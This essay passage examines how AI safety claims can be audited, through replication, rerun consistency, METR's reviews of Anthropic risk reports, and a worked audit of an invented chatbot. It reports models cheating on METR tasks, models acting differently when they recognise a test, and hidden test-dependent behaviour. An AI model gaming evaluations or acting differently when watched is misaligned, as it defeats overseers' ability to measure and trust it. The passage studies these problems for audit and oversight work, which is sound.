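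Anthropic's results for OpenAI's models partly matched OpenAI's own. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often went along with misuse. In OpenAI's test with disguised questions, o3 had also been robust, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had been easier to fool. Anthropic's good result for o3 is more convincing than OpenAI's own, since a competitor had no reason to favor the model.

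OpenAI and Anthropic reached different findings on o4-mini. OpenAI found it generally robust against disguised questions, while Anthropic tested it in simulated scenarios. The model may withstand a disguised question but fail over a longer exchange, so both findings could be correct, as can happen when fact-checkers check slightly different versions of a claim.

No published case from 2026 appears to compare a developer's score with an outside team's score on the same test. The nearest is METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the gap was between METR's own results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

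According to eWeek's July 2026 article on the test, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. For the same model and tasks, the scoring rule changed the result about 24-fold, so two auditors who each reported one of these figures would seem to be describing different models.

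### Answering correctly once and answering correctly every time

A score can also change between two identical runs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They asked 18 models every question six times.

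The five most reliable models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

For a single question, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

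(ways to choose 4 of the correct answers) / (ways to choose 4 of the 6 answers)

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its score for a single try is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries, and in 5 of them all four answers are correct, so its score for four correct tries is 33%. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a family of four questions like this one would score about 1%.

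On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A rerun will reproduce the consistent errors but may miss the occasional ones. In four tries, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave both right and wrong answers on about 0.4% of questions, while Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so on 31%. One run is therefore much better evidence about Astra than about Flash-Lite.

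If a company claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the model might always answer the same 1%, or it might have a 1% chance of answering any request. Either model would score about 99% if a team tried each request once. If the team tried each request ten times, the first model would still have answered only 1% of them, but the second would have answered about 10% at least once.

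The amount of reasoning a tester allows can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 16 correctly in 35% of families at low effort and in 68% at its highest setting, while the results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A report that names the model but omits the effort setting could therefore be off by more than 30 points for Sonnet 5.5.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual human raters answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

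Kelly and colleagues also work for Google, and a Google model graded the answers, including those from Google's own systems. To check the grading, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly defensible. This check helps rule out unfair failures, but it can't find wrong answers that the grader passed.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

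METR has also reviewed risk reports by Anthropic without running new tests of the models. This is similar to an editor reading a reporter's draft and notes. The editor can find a missing step in the argument or a source that doesn't support it, but usually has to trust that the reporter copied the figures correctly.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
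| Anthropic's subject | Risk of sabotage, which it called very low but not negligible | Risk of sabotage | Catastrophic risk from automated research and development, which it called very low |
| Evidence METR saw | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials | Unredacted report and other materials | The report, non-public materials and some information from an earlier review |
| METR's assessment | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment | Evidence generally clear, with more analysis needed in places | Report does not adequately support its conclusion |

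METR's reviews state the claim precisely enough for a reader to know what METR is judging. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that the models posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", and notes that Anthropic applied the argument to some future models. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version before giving METR's own assessment, with separate headings for the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. This layout lets a reader accept METR's description of the evidence while disagreeing with its judgement.

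METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that a reviewer with privileged access can still publish an unfavourable verdict. METR judged Anthropic's argument inadequate, which is different from finding that the risk was high. The closest fact-checking label to METR's verdict is Snopes' "Unproven".

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews because Anthropic's reports were changing. For the sabotage report, METR (2026) reviewed a version from 11 February and another that it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. For the May review, METR (2026) recommends reading its original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Keeping both versions serves the same purpose as PolitiFact's archived copies. If a developer fixes every weakness before publication,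 the report is better, but readers who see only the final text can't tell what the reviewer caught.

Readers also need to know whether the withheld material mattered. In its pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). Readers can't verify this, but it is far more useful than an unexplained redaction. A second reviewer could read the withheld passages and say whether they agree.

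Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Those at Anthropic would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact secrets and legally privileged material, but not findings it simply disliked. Chiodo told Krywko that a developer which reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some security details would help attackers. The law professor Lilian Edwards made a better objection, that redactions would become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She and Chiodo also worry that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will come to identify with them.

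METR takes no payment for its evaluations and reviews, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It still depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but OpenAI could still have blocked publication.

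Outside review is also still optional. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### What a handful of repeats can establish

Most AI audits are never repeated. The few repeats show that even careful teams make certain errors, but not how often. One of the three institutes in the 2024 exercise had a faulty GSM8K score. If each team had the same chance of such a fault, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

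The repeated cases aren't a random sample either. The institutes mostly used open models, which anyone can run. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered for their exchange, and METR can review internal evidence only from companies that provide it. A developer with something to hide would be unlikely to release an open model, volunteer for an exchange or share internal evidence, so the error rate among unrepeated audits could be higher.

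A regulator could get a much better estimate of how often published scores are wrong by choosing 60 at random and having a second team rerun each test. If six were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 21%. The second team would need the original prompts, settings, scoring rules and outputs, because differences in these account for nearly all the score gaps that testers have explained.

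Anyone rerunning a test would also need the original model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, so they had to leave it out. A team that didn't notice the switch could have published Gemini 3.6 Flash's score as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Developers would have to keep a tested version available, at least to auditors, until the period for reruns ended.

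## A fact-checking procedure applied to an AI safety claim, and where it stops working

Others can repeat an audit only if the auditor chose the method beforehand and wrote it down. The example below follows one claim from start to finish to show what this involves. The company Larkfield, its chatbot Heron and all the results are invented.

### Fixing the claim and the rules

Larkfield advertises that Heron refuses at least 99% of requests for help with bank fraud. This claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the version, the settings, the language or the meaning of "refuses". The auditor and Larkfield agree on a more precise wording: Heron 3.1, as sold to the public on 1 March with its default settings, refuses at least 99% of English-language requests for practical help in defrauding bank customers.

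They also need a rule for partial help. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule from SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. An answer that fulfils part of a request counts as compliance, even if it carries a disclaimer. Under this rule, Heron fails if it warns that fraud is a crime and then drafts the fake message from the bank.

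The auditor collects 20,000 requests from abuse reports and red-team records. Larkfield approves the criteria for inclusion and sees 100 examples, which the auditor then removes from the pool. A computer draws 400 of the remaining requests at random, and the auditor submits each to Heron once. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's prompts without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text among the prompts so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

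Finally, the auditor sets the verdict rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Larkfield's claim allows a failure rate of at most 1%. The auditor will calculate a 95% interval for the true failure rate and call the claim "contradicted" if the whole interval is above 1%, "supported" if it is all below 1%, and "unresolved" otherwise.

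The auditor uses the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of failures in the sample, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) warns that this method gives poor and erratic results when a rate is very high or very low, particularly in small samples. With no failures in 400 prompts, the textbook interval would be 0% to 0%, which would imply that Heron never fails. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 0.95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that moving the centre away from p helps keep the interval from shrinking to nothing or extending below zero.

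For a sample of 400, the rule works out as follows:

| Failures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Supported |
| 1 to 7 | Unresolved |
| 8 or more | Contradicted |

The test is much better at contradicting the claim than at confirming it. Even if Heron failed on 0.5% of requests, half the rate Larkfield's claim allows, it would get through 400 prompts without a failure only about 13% of the time. A company confident in its claim should therefore ask for a larger sample, such as 2,000 prompts, where ten failures would be few enough for "supported".

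### Grading, adjudication and the reply

Two raters grade the 400 answers separately. The auditor has mixed in answers from other companies' models and removed the names.

| | Second rater: refusal | Second rater: failure |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: refusal | 380 | 6 |
| First rater: failure | 6 | 8 |

The raters agree on 97% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.56 because failures are rare. Of the 20 answers that at least one rater called a failure, they agree on eight.

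A third rater, who can't see the earlier grades, then decides the 12 disputed answers and finds four more failures, bringing the total to 12. The auditor should mix some agreed refusals into this rater's batch, say 38 of the 380, to look for mistakes that the first two raters share. One failure among the 38 would suggest that the first two missed about ten in total. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, since they could still have missed as many as 35.

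The auditor chose this adjudication rule in advance, but readers should see what other rules would have given:

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say so | 8 | 2.0% | 1.02% to 3.9% |
| Both say so, or the third rater decides so | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Either rater says so | 20 | 5.0% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

The verdict is "contradicted" under every rule, but under the first, seven unanimous failures instead of eight would have left the claim unresolved. With eight failures, the claim would also be unresolved under the textbook interval, which starts at 0.6%, or the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact but cautious alternative that starts at about 0.9%. With the 12 failures that the third rater's decisions produce, all three intervals are entirely above 1%. If Heron's true failure rate were exactly 1%, fewer than one test in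 1,000 would find 12 or more failures.

The margin is comfortable because Larkfield claimed so much. If it had claimed a refusal rate of 97%, counting every answer that either rater flagged would have contradicted the claim, while the other two rules would have left it unresolved. The auditor could then have chosen the verdict by choosing the rule, so the auditor has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

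Larkfield now sees the draft. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and that auditors should document these replies. Larkfield would have to overturn five of the 12 failures to change the verdict to "unresolved". The auditor has someone recheck each disputed failure along with a randomly chosen pass, so that rechecking can raise the number of failures as well as lower it.

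The published report gives the agreed wording, both tables, the verdict, Larkfield's reply and examples of failures with usable details removed. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) likewise recommends that auditors disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined. If someone later finds a grading mistake, the auditor corrects the count, dates the correction and keeps the old version online.

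A model judge could grade answers to all 20,000 requests cheaply, but the auditor shouldn't treat its grades as human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a real judge that had "substantial agreement" with human raters and still produced a convincing but false finding. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a smaller set of human grades and corrects for it. Suppose the judge flags 4% of all the answers and 4% of the 400 that people also graded. If people found failures in only 3% of those 400, the judge overstates the rate by one percentage point, and the corrected estimate is 3%. The confidence interval must also allow for uncertainty in the correction.

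### What a four-step scale would add

Suppose the auditor had to choose between "supported", "mostly supported", "mostly contradicted" and "contradicted". Heron refused 97% of requests instead of the 99% Larkfield claimed. One auditor could call this a small shortfall and choose "mostly supported". Another could point out that Heron helped three times as often as Larkfield said it would, and choose "contradicted". They would have the same evidence and disagree only about how to describe it. PolitiFact and The Washington Post disagreed most in the middle of their scales, and adding intermediate ratings would let AI auditors disagree in the same way.

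Adding more grades to the scale for single answers has a similar effect. If the raters also had to separate partial help from full help, and differed on three of the eight answers they had both marked as failures, their agreement would fall from 97% to about 96%. They would fully agree on only five of the 20 flagged answers. Dividing a category can never raise raw agreement, because raters who disagreed before still disagree.

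A longer scale is still useful where a claim has no threshold of its own. Auditors in Illinois, for example, must judge whether a company has "substantially complied", which is a matter of degree. A longer scale also helps when a correct figure gives a false impression. Suppose Heron refused 99.5% of requests in English but only 80% in Spanish, and Larkfield advertised the first figure without mentioning the language. A rating of "supported" would mislead Spanish speakers, so "supported, but omits an important condition" would be better. Each extra rating should depend on something a second auditor can check, such as whether the company disclosed the languages it tested.

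### Forecasts and claims of absence

Larkfield's claim suits this procedure because it contains a number and describes behaviour that an auditor can sample. Many safety claims do neither. For example, "Heron will not make bank fraud more common" is a forecast. "Heron cannot plan a cyberattack" is a claim that an ability is absent, and a single success by a skilled attacker would refute it, no matter how many random prompts had failed.

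The best reply is that auditors can limit their verdict to what they tested. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who conclude, after three weeks of testing, that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is honest, but its value depends on how hard the auditors looked and how skilled they were. Brundage and colleagues also note that auditors' ability to set an upper limit on a system's risks depends on testing it without its guardrails, in case those fail.

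An auditor can rate a forecast's factual premises and record the prediction to check later, as PolitiFact does with campaign promises. Banks count their fraud losses, so someone could check Larkfield's forecast after a year. But for a forecast that a model won't cause a catastrophe, waiting for the result defeats the purpose of the audit, so the auditor can check only the premises.

### Evidence that auditors can't publish

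In the Heron example, the auditor can publish examples because most bank fraud is already well understood. An auditor who tests whether an AI system will help with biological weapons, or who examines trade secrets, would have to withhold much more.

The best reply is to let a few trusted people check what the public can't. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", who see confidential records but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for audits, including work on company premises. They report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the test, though so far only with small systems not in commercial use. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has published a matrix of kinds of access and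 their security risks (RUSI, 2026).

Such arrangements can preserve most of the rigour but not the openness, because the public has to trust a second reviewer instead of checking the evidence itself. That reviewer should therefore be free to publish a disagreement. An auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed evidence file, so that any later change can be detected.

### Models that change after the audit

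A verdict on Heron 3.1 as sold on 1 March can remain correct and still be useless to someone who buys the product in June. Brundage and colleagues list parts of a product that can change without a new model: filters, hidden instructions, access to tools, and the rules that route requests between models, which may differ between users or times of day. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

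Their plan for findings to expire, called "live certification", requires each certificate to list the conditions it depends on. AI companies and auditors have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. For a claim like Larkfield's, the auditor could require a new test after any change to the model or its filters. The test should use 400 newly drawn requests, because Larkfield may have seen the old ones. Rerunning the test would cost much less than a full investigation of the company. If grading an answer takes two minutes, each rater needs about 13 hours, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000.

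### Models that recognise a test

Checking a politician's remark does not change it, but an AI auditor has to get the model to produce new behaviour, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

A model's awareness of being tested has already prevented one outside assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The model had so often remarked on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research.

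Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An auditor who read only the transcripts would have thought the newer model less aware. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. Signals inside each model separated test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The test questions also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the signals may partly reflect exam-like wording.

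The effect of recognition on refusals is less clear. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes try to do well on a test and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences seem unreal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares reasoning that contained a remark about testing with reasoning that was cut off before the remark and then continued by the model. Refusals were 3.9 percentage points more common after a remark about a safety test. After a remark about a test of abilities, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The comparison excluded cases in which the model mentioned testing again later, which may have affected the results.

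Other researchers have tried to switch off a model's internal recognition of tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The natural conclusion is that the model had behaved well because it noticed the test.

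Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons associated with remarks about testing in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and held them at their normal level of activity. The remarks nearly disappeared and the model refused less often. But the missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. An experimenter trying to switch off awareness of the test may also be switching off some of the refusal mechanism, so the lower refusal rate isn't a reliable estimate of how the model treats ordinary users.

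Removing the remarks doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a kind of label to code more often when a task looked like a test. After they removed every remark they could detect from one model's reasoning, the model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often on test-like tasks than on ordinary ones. In a second, smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the result shows only that such hidden behaviour is possible.

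If Heron refuses more often during tests, its failure rate in ordinary use is above 3%, and the verdict of "contradicted" stands. The same behavior would make a "supported" verdict much less secure. If Heron instead responds as though the test were a game and helps more freely, 3% overstates the ordinary failure rate. The auditor can't tell from the 400 answers alone which of these is happening.

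The best reply is to make the test look like ordinary use. The AI Security Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment for this purpose. For a common kind of request, an auditor could also grade a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If these took place before the audit, Heron's answers couldn't have been affected by signs of a test. However, Larkfield would have to supply the conversations, and samples of 400 are small for this comparison. A difference between 12 failures in the test and 24 in real use would only just exceed what chance could plausibly produce. For rare and catastrophic requests, there may be no real conversations to sample.

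### Developers who control access

The auditor in the example could test Heron by buying a subscription. But NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that outside testers may face claims for breach of contract or copyright. Several respondents to its consultation proposed a legal safe harbour. Larkfield could also recognise the auditor's account and give it a more cautious version of Heron. To rule this out, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the audited model and the public one, though this requires more cooperation from the company.

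Under the White House accord, an outside auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) would let developers choose the timing and depth of outside assessments.

The best reply is to give developers a reason not to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors do. An AI auditor can list every refused request and publish the verdict "not supported: access refused". But this works only if someone has the right to publish a report. A developer that never hires an auditor, or whose contract lets it block publication, can avoid the verdict unless the law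 requires an audit.

### Safety cases as an alternative to one verdict

Even a correct verdict on Heron's refusals doesn't establish whether Heron is safe to sell. A safety case addresses that question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

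Suppose Larkfield's main claim is that releasing Heron 3.1 won't noticeably increase bank fraud. A small part of its safety case, with the auditor's verdicts added, might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Heron refuses at least 99% of fraud requests | Test of 400 prompts | Contradicted |
| A separate filter blocks at least 90% of the harmful answers Heron writes | Filter blocked 11 of the 12 failures | Unresolved |
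| Larkfield closes accounts that repeatedly ask for help with fraud | Company's written statement | Unresolved |

The main claim depends on how the supporting claims combine. If Heron helps with 3% of requests and the filter blocks 90% of those answers, only 0.3% of requests produce help that reaches the user. The main claim could therefore be true even though the first supporting claim failed. Readers who saw only a single verdict of "contradicted" would not know this.

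The calculation assumes that the filter works well on the answers that Heron should have refused to give. A request worded cleverly enough to get past Heron's refusals may produce an answer that also gets past the filter. If the filter blocks only half of such answers, 1.5% of requests get through. Blocking 11 out of 12 answers doesn't settle the matter, because the true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) argues for a systematic record of how people find, assess and resolve defeaters, since without one a company could game an audit and create false confidence.

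Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 already has a similar structure, consisting largely of numbered claims with evidence under each. One claim is that the model cannot undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment, and the evidence includes a discussion of evaluation awareness.

Feakins and colleagues think many safety cases for frontier AI depart too far from established practice. They say aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, whereas AI developers mostly argue that tests before release found nothing wrong. They also criticise one published example for attaching evidence to a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. A badly written safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

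According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because he thinks they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable when the developer writes the case, because a company that has to argue for safety has little reason to look for reasons its argument might be wrong.

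Fact-checking can correct some of this bias. An outside auditor can choose which supporting claims to test, give each a separate verdict and judge whether the main claim still follows. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at the second assurance level verify most or all aspects of a company's safety case. Auditors should also keep earlier versions of the safety case, because Larkfield could respond to the failed test by deleting its claim about refusals and relying on the filter alone.
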